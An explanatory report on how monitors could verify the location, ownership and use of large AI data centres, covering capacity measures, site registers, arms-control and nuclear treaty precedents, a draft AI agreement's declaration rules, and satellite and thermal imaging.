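# Verifying the location, ownership and purpose of large compute facilities

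## What does a monitor have to establish about a compute facility?

Compute verification means checking where large computing facilities are, who controls them and what they run. "Compute" means computing power. Most interest in verification comes from proposals to limit or watch the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a government that wants to know who is building these systems can start by looking for the chips. The monitor may be an international inspectorate, a national regulator, a research group or an intelligence service.

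### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is one or more nearby buildings that house chips specialised for training AI models or running them to answer requests. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The research group Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a chip owner or an operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them, so one "site" can be a whole campus.

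The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard AI rack from the American chip company Nvidia holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the building to chillers or cooling towers. These need open air, so they stand on the roof or alongside the walls, where they are visible in satellite images. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, and sometimes also from gas turbines on the site. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages.

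Sources describe the size of a compute facility by its IT power or its total facility power. IT power is the electrical power used by servers, network equipment and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling and other building loads and is 20 to 50% higher, so a monitor has to know which of the two a source is quoting. In March 2026, Epoch AI put the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves the AI company OpenAI, at 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power.

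The other measure is computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. It lets a monitor add up chips of different makes and ages. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a site's peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the rate of a single H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Most of the largest training runs use this coarse 8-bit format. The result is the site's maximum capacity, so an idle data centre has the same H100e as a busy one with the same chips.

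As a rule of thumb, 1 MW of IT power supports about 1,000 H100e, but the ratio varies by site. By Epoch AI's estimates in December 2026, Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW but only 818,000 H100e, or about 790 per megawatt, probably because Amazon fills its sites with Trainium, a chip it designed itself. New Carlisle has more power and Abilene has more compute, so which site counts as larger under a treaty would depend on whether the limit is in megawatts or H100e.

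Estimating the number of physical chips from IT power also requires accounting for the power used by the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds roughly 74% to each chip's rated power to cover this. If each chip is rated at 1 kilowatt, 100 MW of IT power runs about 57,000 chips, while dividing by the rated power alone would give 100,000.

### Why agreements start from hardware

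*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through its chips. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in one place, so outsiders have something to detect. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them far more easily than data, algorithms or a finished model. Computing power is also easy to count. Finally, very few firms can make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

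The cost of a large facility also helps a monitor. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Spending on that scale involves contracts, permits and thousands of construction workers, all of which provide evidence of the project.

A monitor usually has to find the hardware first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls the location of compute "often a necessary step" towards verifying anything else about it. The paper allows that security features in future chips might let governments control the chips without knowing where they are.

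Hardware is still only a proxy for the work that most of these proposals aim to prevent, such as training a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit in response, and would then cover smaller facilities, which are harder to find.

No international agreement limiting AI compute is in force as of December 2026. One draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track chips. Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from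 US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The understanding does not limit how much compute anyone may own.

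National rules already depend on facts about particular sites. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official enforcing such a rule cannot tell which data centres break it from their addresses alone.

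### Location, ownership and purpose

A monitor has to establish a compute facility's location (where the equipment is), ownership (who controls it) and purpose (what it runs). The evidence for each comes from different sources, and establishing one seldom settles another.

Ownership is the least clear-cut, because several parties can have control at once. The operator runs the building, the chip owner owns the hardware inside it, and the compute user runs its work on the chips. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe is building the campus, the software company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The name on the gate would identify at most one of the three. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing systems, cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely through cloud services.

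Establishing a facility's purpose is a further step. A monitor that knows OpenAI is the user cannot tell from this alone whether the chips are training a new model or serving an old one to customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used.

In an invented example, a register lists Harrow Lane as a 40 MW data centre (so about 40,000 H100e) that a weather-forecasting company owns and uses for its forecasts. In November 2026 the monitor buys a new satellite image, finds the building in the right place with its chillers installed, and marks the record as confirmed. But the company sold the chips to an investment fund in May 2025, and the fund rents them to an AI laboratory that is training a large model. The monitor is right about the location but wrong about the ownership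 and purpose, and no satellite image could have corrected those errors.

If the forecasting company had instead kept its chips and its line of work but moved half of the racks to another town, the register would be right about owner and use but wrong about where much of the equipment was.

### The site record

A site record is an entry in a register or database that links a place to a name, an owner, a use and a date. A good record dates each part separately. Harrow Lane's record might look like this.

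| Part of the record | Entry | Last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Harrow Lane Data Centre | March 2025 |
| Unique identifier | DC-0417 | Fixed at registration |
| Coordinates | Latitude and longitude of the main hall | November 2026 |
| Owner | Weather-forecasting company (building and chips) | March 2025 |
| Use | Weather forecasting | March 2025 |

If the register gave a single date for the whole record, it would show November 2026 for every entry, and a reader could not tell that nobody had checked the owner since before the sale. The entries for owner and use were once correct but are now out of date. Capacity figures go out of date even faster. Abilene's capacity rose from 206 MW in March 2026 to 824 MW by December, so by then the March figure was only a quarter of the actual capacity.

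The unique identifier is a code that stays with the site when its name or owner changes. Names are poor identifiers because they can go out of date. Epoch AI's database lists one campus as "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle" because Anthropic uses the chips and Amazon owns them, and that name would be misleading if either company were replaced.

Existing records of compute facilities are incomplete. Epoch AI's database lists a name and country for all 96 of its data centres, a street address for 82, a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71. It marks the owner and user entries as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which is good practice and rare. It has no field for what the chips are running.

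A declared site is a facility whose existence, location and use its owner or government has reported to a monitoring body. An undeclared site is one that the owner or government has a duty to report but has not. If a law covers only data centres above a certain size, a smaller one is not undeclared, even if little is known about it. Baker and colleagues also distinguish undeclared facilities from undeclared uses of declared facilities. Harrow Lane is an example of the second, a declared site with an undeclared use. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations would separately declare which large compute clusters they own and how they use them, and the monitor would check both declarations for errors and omissions.

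### Two kinds of error

A monitor that searches for sites can make two kinds of error. It can flag a site that is not what it is looking for (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Cryptocurrency mines are obvious candidates for false positives because, like AI data centres, they draw a large, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Their paper also describes a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, including a university cluster.

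When a monitor searches for something rare, false positives can outnumber real finds. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, of which 20 are undeclared AI data centres, and a search method catches 90% of the real ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 18 real sites and about 100 other buildings. More than five in six flags will be wrong, and each wrong flag leads to a needless inspection or a false accusation. A stricter method would produce fewer false alarms but would usually miss more real sites. The right balance depends on what the monitor does with a flag.

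Both errors can also occur at a site with a publicly known address. For a monitor looking for large training runs, Harrow Lane is a false negative.

### Who keeps records now

Companies hold the fullest records, but only of their own sites and contracts, and they often don't disclose who rents what. Commercial data firms sell lists of data centres, and local authorities in the United States publish many of the building and air-quality permits that a new site needs.

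The European Union has gone further than most towards an official register. A European Commission regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) require each entry to include the data centre's name, owner and operator. Entries also include its location and type, and operators must report again by 15 May each year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The regulation is about energy efficiency, and it applies to a bank's server hall as well as an AI campus.

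Research groups study facilities from outside, using public evidence. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79% that reflects how uncertain the world total is. Intelligence services can add intercepted communications and human sources without anyone's permission. Others can't easily check their findings, which Baker and colleagues count as a drawback when several states have to trust the same record. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would add a new register of where the chips are.

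## How do treaties record a site, and what would an AI agreement have states declare?

Governments that want a register of AI data centres can borrow from treaties that already record sensitive sites. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to report industrial plants that could make them. Under all three, a state reports what it has and where, and inspectors compare the report with what they find.

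### Missiles and bombers under New START

New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026 and capped the United States and Russia at 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each. The two governments exchanged databases of their missile, submarine and bomber bases, storage sites and factories, with coordinates and the number of weapons at each.

The entry for each site open to inspection came with a diagram. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the diagram's title had to give the facility's name, function and coordinates, and the date the state prepared the diagram. The diagram was drawn to scale and marked the boundary of the area open to inspectors and every structure meant for missiles or bombers, including the entrances and outlines of underground ones. This covers most of what a good site record needs. It leaves out the owner, which didn't need to be listed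 because only governments own strategic missiles.

Under the treaty, each state also used its own technology to put a unique identifying number on every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, and could never change that number. Each missile carried the number on its first stage and on the canister or container that held it. For a deployed missile, the number also appeared on or near the launcher, where inspectors could reach it.

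Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and, within four hours of landing, named the site they wanted to see. From then on the host could not move missiles or bombers out of it. The inspectors read the identifiers and compared them with the database. A missile with an unlisted identifier, or with one listed at another base, would have been evidence of a mistake or a violation.

Such a database goes out of date whenever a missile moves, so each side had to report a change within five days and reissue its full data every six months. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so the other could track it from the start. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

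The five-day deadline came from START I, signed in 1991. The U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for that treaty required each notice to give the type and number of weapons affected, their location and the date of the change. Notices included a unique identifier only for missiles on mobile launchers. New START extended identifiers to all the missiles and bombers it covered.

Arms treaties also had rules for facilities that changed function or closed. A list of START I side agreements published by the U.S. Department of Defense includes one on giving notice before a facility changes function and another on changing the boundaries on site diagrams. Under New START, a closed facility remained listed as a "formerly declared facility", with the last diagram from when it was in use, and inspectors could go back to check that it had not returned to its old use.

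None of this is operating now. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026), and it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year, though without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States did not respond before the treaty lapsed (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Accepting the offer would have preserved the caps but not the record-keeping. Without fresh Russian data during the suspension, American officials could judge only that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

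### Nuclear sites

IAEA safeguards start from "design information". A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement describes each of its nuclear facilities to the agency, including its purpose, capacity, location and layout. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description. The state must report any modification relevant to safeguards before making it.

Iran and the IAEA have disagreed over when a state must declare a new nuclear facility. The original rule gave states until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the 1990s the IAEA began to require a declaration as soon as a state decided to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it would return to the older rule, and in September 2009 it told the agency about an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Qom. Iran said it had not yet been required to declare the plant, and the IAEA disagreed. An AI agreement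 would need to settle in advance when a data centre must be declared, because one can stand for months before any chips arrive.

Design information covers only places that hold nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, which most states have adopted, also requires states to declare what surrounds those places. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) defines a "site" as the area that the state marks out in its design information, together with installations at the same location that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. Closed-down facilities also count as sites. For each site, the state must supply a map and a general description of every building, including its use and, if not obvious from that use, its contents. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement* that Austria and other European countries signed has the same requirement.

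A state sends its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect. It then sends an update by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, even if only to report that nothing has changed. Requiring a report of no change is useful because a missing update might otherwise mean that nobody had looked.

Inspectors can normally visit any place on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. The host may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

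### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI, because private companies own most of the industrial sites it covers. It defines a site at three levels. A "unit" is the equipment needed to produce or process a chemical. A "plant" is a building or area that contains one or more units. A "plant site" is one or more plants under the same operational control, along with shared offices, workshops and utilities.

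For a site that handles the more tightly controlled industrial chemicals, the declaration gives the site's name and address and the company that owns or operates it. For each plant, it gives the building number, main activities and production capacity. The quantity that triggers a declaration depends on how dangerous the chemical is, from 1 kilogram for one incapacitating agent to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic chemicals.

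States make their first declarations within 30 days of joining. Each year, they report what their plants did within 90 days of the year's end. For the scheduled chemicals, they also forecast their plants' activities at least 60 days before the new year begins. If a company later adds an activity that was not in the forecast, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. For the few facilities that make small permitted amounts of the most dangerous agents, the state must give 180 days' notice of any planned change to what it has declared.

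The forecast lets inspectors compare a plant with what its owner planned to do, as well as with what its owner reports having done.

### What the deadlines do

| System | First declaration | Regular update | Notice of particular changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (expired) | 45 days after entry into force | Every six months | Within 5 days of the change; 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory |
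| Additional Protocol | 180 days | By 15 May, for the previous calendar year | Each quarter for exports of listed equipment |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 days | Past activity within 90 days of the year's end; planned activity 60 days before the year begins | 5 days before an activity missing from the forecast |

A declaration replaces a vague suspicion that is hard to check, such as that a country has too many missiles, with a specific claim that a visit can prove false. If the country declares twelve missiles, identified by number, at a particular base, inspectors can check the claim in an afternoon.

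The deadline for reporting changes determines whether a mismatch between a declaration and what inspectors find is a violation. If a missile left its listed base three weeks ago and the owner had five days to report the move, an unreported absence breaks the treaty, but it wouldn't if the owner had until next May. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that turns a workshop on a nuclear site into an ordinary laboratory on 2 January 2026 may not have to report it until 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. The agency accepts such delays partly because nuclear plants change slowly. AI data centres change faster, and the capacity of the one at Abilene quadrupled in nine months.

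### What the draft AI agreement would have states declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the fullest treaty text so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built soon. The draft is therefore much stricter than an agreement between less worried governments would be, but its reporting rules would also suit a milder treaty.

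The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, it defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Every covered cluster would have to be in a facility the state has declared.

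The threshold is very low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single standard AI rack with 72 chips is well over the limit. The memory limit can reduce the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would be enough. The drafters added the memory limit to stop people from spreading a training run over many small clusters.

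The limit of 16 H100s is based on how fast they could train a model. If training uses half of the chips' peak capacity, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, they do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could still train a prohibited model, but only very slowly.

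Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and how they connect to each other. States would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a new international body would have to approve the move, which inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working until the body had certified their destruction, so that a state couldn't report chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

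The draft's register has no entry for the owner, the operator or the compute user. Under other articles, the international body would track every sale of AI chips, so it would learn that Harrow Lane's chips had a new owner. Neither the register nor the sales records would show who was renting the chips. To learn that, the body would depend on checks of what the chips run, which the draft requires at every declared cluster.

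#### Consolidating the chips

The draft is meant to reduce the number of sites that need monitoring. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where it is if inspectors can fit it with monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, but they would still own the chips and would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. The draft is less definite about clusters between those sizes. States should also avoid mixing AI chips with other computers at declared facilities, and should keep sites easy to reach, which the text suggests could mean within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

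Consolidating chips in a few known places makes inspection easier. It is also meant to make the chips easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. A state that fears an attack could see the register as a target list and want its chips more spread out.

#### Chips that already exist

The drafters reject proposals that concentrate on new chips. These proposals rest on the assumption that production is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of the total. The drafters argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, and that a small share of a large total can still be enough for a prohibited training run.

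To find existing chips, governments would first require owners to report them. Officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies, and interview technicians. Governments could also pay people to hand over their chips or move them to a monitored site. Smuggling would leave the sales records incomplete, and the draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

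An appendix to the draft agreement gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters because, on the drafters' assumptions, they would need the least time to complete a prohibited run.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
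| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

If a secret training run began on the day the agreement took effect, monitors would reach each cluster by about the time its run could finish. The very largest clusters are an exception because they could finish a run within hours. Under the draft, governments would begin tracking these clusters before the agreement takes effect.

The appendix's timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster. A government that found a 50-chip cluster in month ten would be on schedule under the appendix but in breach of the agreement. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses, and this conflict would need fixing because other parties might treat the late registration as evidence of cheating.

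The threshold would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability drops by a factor of three each year, so a limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than 1 after three. By then the register would have to cover single chips in private homes. The draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, because otherwise a register based on cluster size would soon stop being useful. These restrictions are the most contentious part of the draft.

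### Other proposals

Earlier work put less weight on declarations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identified ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs that a government is trying to hide. Five need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would build location tracking and reporting into the chips.

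Several of these methods work much better with a declaration to compare against. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in chip imports "far exceeding the known requirements of declared facilities" in a region. If no facilities have been declared, customs officers have no figure to compare the imports with. The paper does not specify what a declaration should contain, and the later draft agreement's main addition is to do so.

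*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends organising the record by chip and treating data centres as secondary. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several sites can increasingly share one training run, so the boundary of a site now matters less. But the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites once and install cameras, mainly to make sure the chips do not leave. After that, they would only need to track chips that are moved.

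A register of chips can reveal omissions that a register of sites would miss, because it can be checked against factory output. The chips at known sites plus those certified as destroyed have to equal that output, and any shortfall shows that some are missing, even if nobody knows where they went. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares five families of possible agreements and, according to IAPS, makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the project was based, describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe. That standard helps decide what states should declare. A large data centre's coordinates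 reveal little, because satellites can already see it. Governments and companies will resist handing over a list of its customers or of the models it is training, which would reveal a great deal, unless inspectors can check the list without keeping a copy.

### Reporting duties that already exist

The European Union's reporting scheme for data centres has a threshold of 500 kilowatts of IT power, or roughly 500 H100e, which is about 30 times the threshold in the draft agreement. A company could run a cluster of 300 H100s in Europe without having to report it.

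Larger sites report their location, owner and operator, along with their energy use, water use and other measures of efficiency. They do not report how many AI chips they have, who owns the chips or who rents them. The entry for the type of data centre records whether a site is a company's own server hall or a building shared by several customers, but not what the computers are used for. If Harrow Lane were in the EU, its entry could still be completely accurate after the sale of the chips, because the weather-forecasting company still owns the building.

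The scheme has other limits for a monitor. It exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection, which are some of the sites a rival government would most want to know about. The Commission publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators report once a year on the previous year, so a large AI campus might not appear in the database until more than a year after it opened. These limits are acceptable in a law on energy efficiency, and the EU could add a few questions about chips far more easily than it could start a new register.

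In October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, or about 50,000 H100e by Epoch AI's measure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Which treaty devices suit AI chips

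*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's tools with the needs of AI governance one mechanism at a time. This is sensible because some treaty mechanisms transfer to AI much better than others.

An AI agreement could easily adopt dated site diagrams, because a data centre is a fixed building with a boundary. A diagram could show its halls, substation and cooling equipment. The agreement could also adopt the rule on formerly declared facilities, which may matter more for AI than for missiles. An empty data centre keeps its power supply and cooling, so an owner could refill it with chips much faster than a government could build a new one.

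The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a site is harder to copy because it relies on a single operational control, and three companies share control of Abilene. An AI agreement could make the operator responsible for the building and the chip owner responsible for the hardware, with each filing its own declaration. Disagreements between the declarations would be useful evidence.

Treaties' unique identifiers could in principle work for AI chips, which already have serial numbers, but there are far more chips to track. New START covered at most a few thousand missiles and bombers, all large and hard to lose, while a single AI campus can have hundreds of thousands of chips, fixed inside servers and covered by cooling plates.

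Inspectors could pick a random sample of serial numbers from the register and have the operator produce those chips. If 1,000 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 17 were missing, just enough to form a covered cluster under the draft agreement, inspectors would need to sample about 16,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore practical for detecting thousands of missing chips, but poorly suited to enforcing a threshold of 16.

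A monitor could partly solve this by numbering and sealing whole racks, much as New START repeated each missile's number on the canister around it. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, which a team could check in a few days. The IAEA already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures in the draft agreement. But technicians would break a seal each time they opened a rack to replace a faulty part.

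Repairs also complicate notices of movement. If a site with 100,000 chips replaced 5% of them each year, reporting each replacement separately would produce 5,000 notices a year from that site alone. New START produced about 25,000 in twelve years. Operators also cannot give 14 days' notice of a fault. A workable rule would probably let them report routine replacements in batches and require advance notice only for moving whole racks and for anything that leaves the site.

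Existing oversight of private companies suggests that commercial ownership is less of an obstacle. The United States passed a law in 1998 to bring private chemical companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two government inspectors work permanently at each American commercial nuclear power plant. Companies would still want protection for their designs and customer lists, and compensation if they had to move their chips.

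Nuclear inspectors can detect past work even after the material has gone, because uranium and plutonium leave tiny particles on walls and equipment that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips leave no comparable trace. If an owner removes them before inspectors arrive, the inspectors may be able to tell from the empty racks that the hall held equipment, but they cannot tell which chips were there or where they are now.

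## What can satellite images show about a data centre?

A monitor can check part of a declaration from space without asking the host for permission. Arms-control agreements use the term "national technical means" for the satellites and other sensors a state uses to monitor another without entering its territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives satellites a supporting role. It describes them as less precise than inspectors but able to reveal large differences between a declared site and the real one. Anyone can now buy images good enough for this, and most published evidence on data centres comes from research groups that bought such images.

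### What becomes visible at each resolution

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table shows how much difference resolution makes, using the example of a fan 5.5 metres across, the size found on a large cooling tower.

| Resolution | Ground in one pixel | Width of a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 m² | Half a pixel | Cleared land, new roads, outlines of large buildings |
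| 50 cm | 0.25 m² | 11 pixels | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm | 0.09 m² | 18 pixels | Small fans on individual cooling units |

Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, photographs most land every few days and provides free images at ten-metre resolution. The images are too coarse to identify equipment, but Epoch AI uses them to work out when land was cleared and roofs were finished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) treats 50 cm as the minimum resolution for recognising a data centre's main features. Seeing the smallest fans requires 30 cm or better.

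Images at these finer resolutions usually cost money. Commercial suppliers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a single recent image can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth shows sharp images for free, but users cannot choose the date.

### Cooling units, generators and substations

To identify a data centre in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation outside the main hall. The hall is a poor clue on its own because warehouses are also large and flat-roofed, often with pale roofs that reflect sunlight. A building with only trucks and loading bays along its walls is probably a warehouse.

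Cooling equipment is the most informative feature. From above, a cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, looks like a block with a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans. At Abilene, rows of chillers with 24 fans each stand beside the data halls.

Some data centres have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's method for estimating power does not cover this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, although their cooling towers are outside.

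Ordinary buildings can also have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey that found them at 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m², compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower beside a huge building is therefore weak evidence of a data centre, much weaker than a row of them beside a small building.

Backup generators are usually diesel units in plain rectangular containers, lined up along the side of the hall. They have exhaust stacks and no fans on top, which helps distinguish them from chillers. Operators often install enough to power the whole site during an outage, so the generators' combined capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, many of which have much less backup power than they need to run at full load.

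A substation in the United States is typically an open grey yard with transformers and metal frames. In China, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building. A substation next to a data centre may also supply the neighbours, and a data centre may get its electricity from equipment some distance away, which an analyst who looked only around the data halls would miss. The AI company xAI first powered Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

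All three kinds of equipment serve computers in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

### Heat and radar

An ordinary image shows that a chiller exists. A thermal image, which records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, can show whether it is running.

Commercial thermal images have recently become much sharper. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026 and had begun commercial operations by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), the company's chief executive compared HotSat-2 with the public Landsat and Copernicus satellites: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building."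 At HotSat-2's resolution of 3.5 metres, a chiller 12 metres long would span three or four pixels, enough to appear as a warm patch but not enough to count its fans.

SatVu has published a thermal image of a large American data centre in which some of the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm and others are not. The company says this shows which parts of the site were active. SatVu is describing its own product, but the physics is fairly simple. The site was the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Thermal images can therefore distinguish a busy site from an idle one, but a cryptocurrency mine and an AI data centre may look alike in them.

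A monitor would learn more from repeated thermal images than from a single one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. The paper also suggests thermal images as one way to confirm that a data centre has no power, which would be useful if a government had promised to switch it off.

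Older, lower-resolution satellites can provide a longer record. The Pulitzer Center describes 25 years of satellite data that show a warmer area around a data centre in Pando, Uruguay. Such a record can show when a site began to warm its surroundings, but it does not measure how much power the site uses.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal frames and equipment reflect microwaves strongly, so radar could track construction in places that are often overcast. It would probably be worse than a good photograph for counting fans, because radar images are grainy. Little evidence shows how well radar does either task at data centres. The Federation of American Scientists lists both radar and thermal imaging as subjects for further research.

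### From discovery to a power estimate

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another group's database, and then looks for the exact site. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre that they had already identified in Indiana. If searching the images fails, the researchers look for an address in permits and other documents.

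Once they have the location, the researchers collect older images to date each stage of construction and buy high-resolution images to count the cooling equipment. They sometimes add video or thermal images from drones. They also read local permits, which may list the generators, the number of buildings planned and the owner. But the plans in a permit can change. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, construction of the second phase paused in January 2025.

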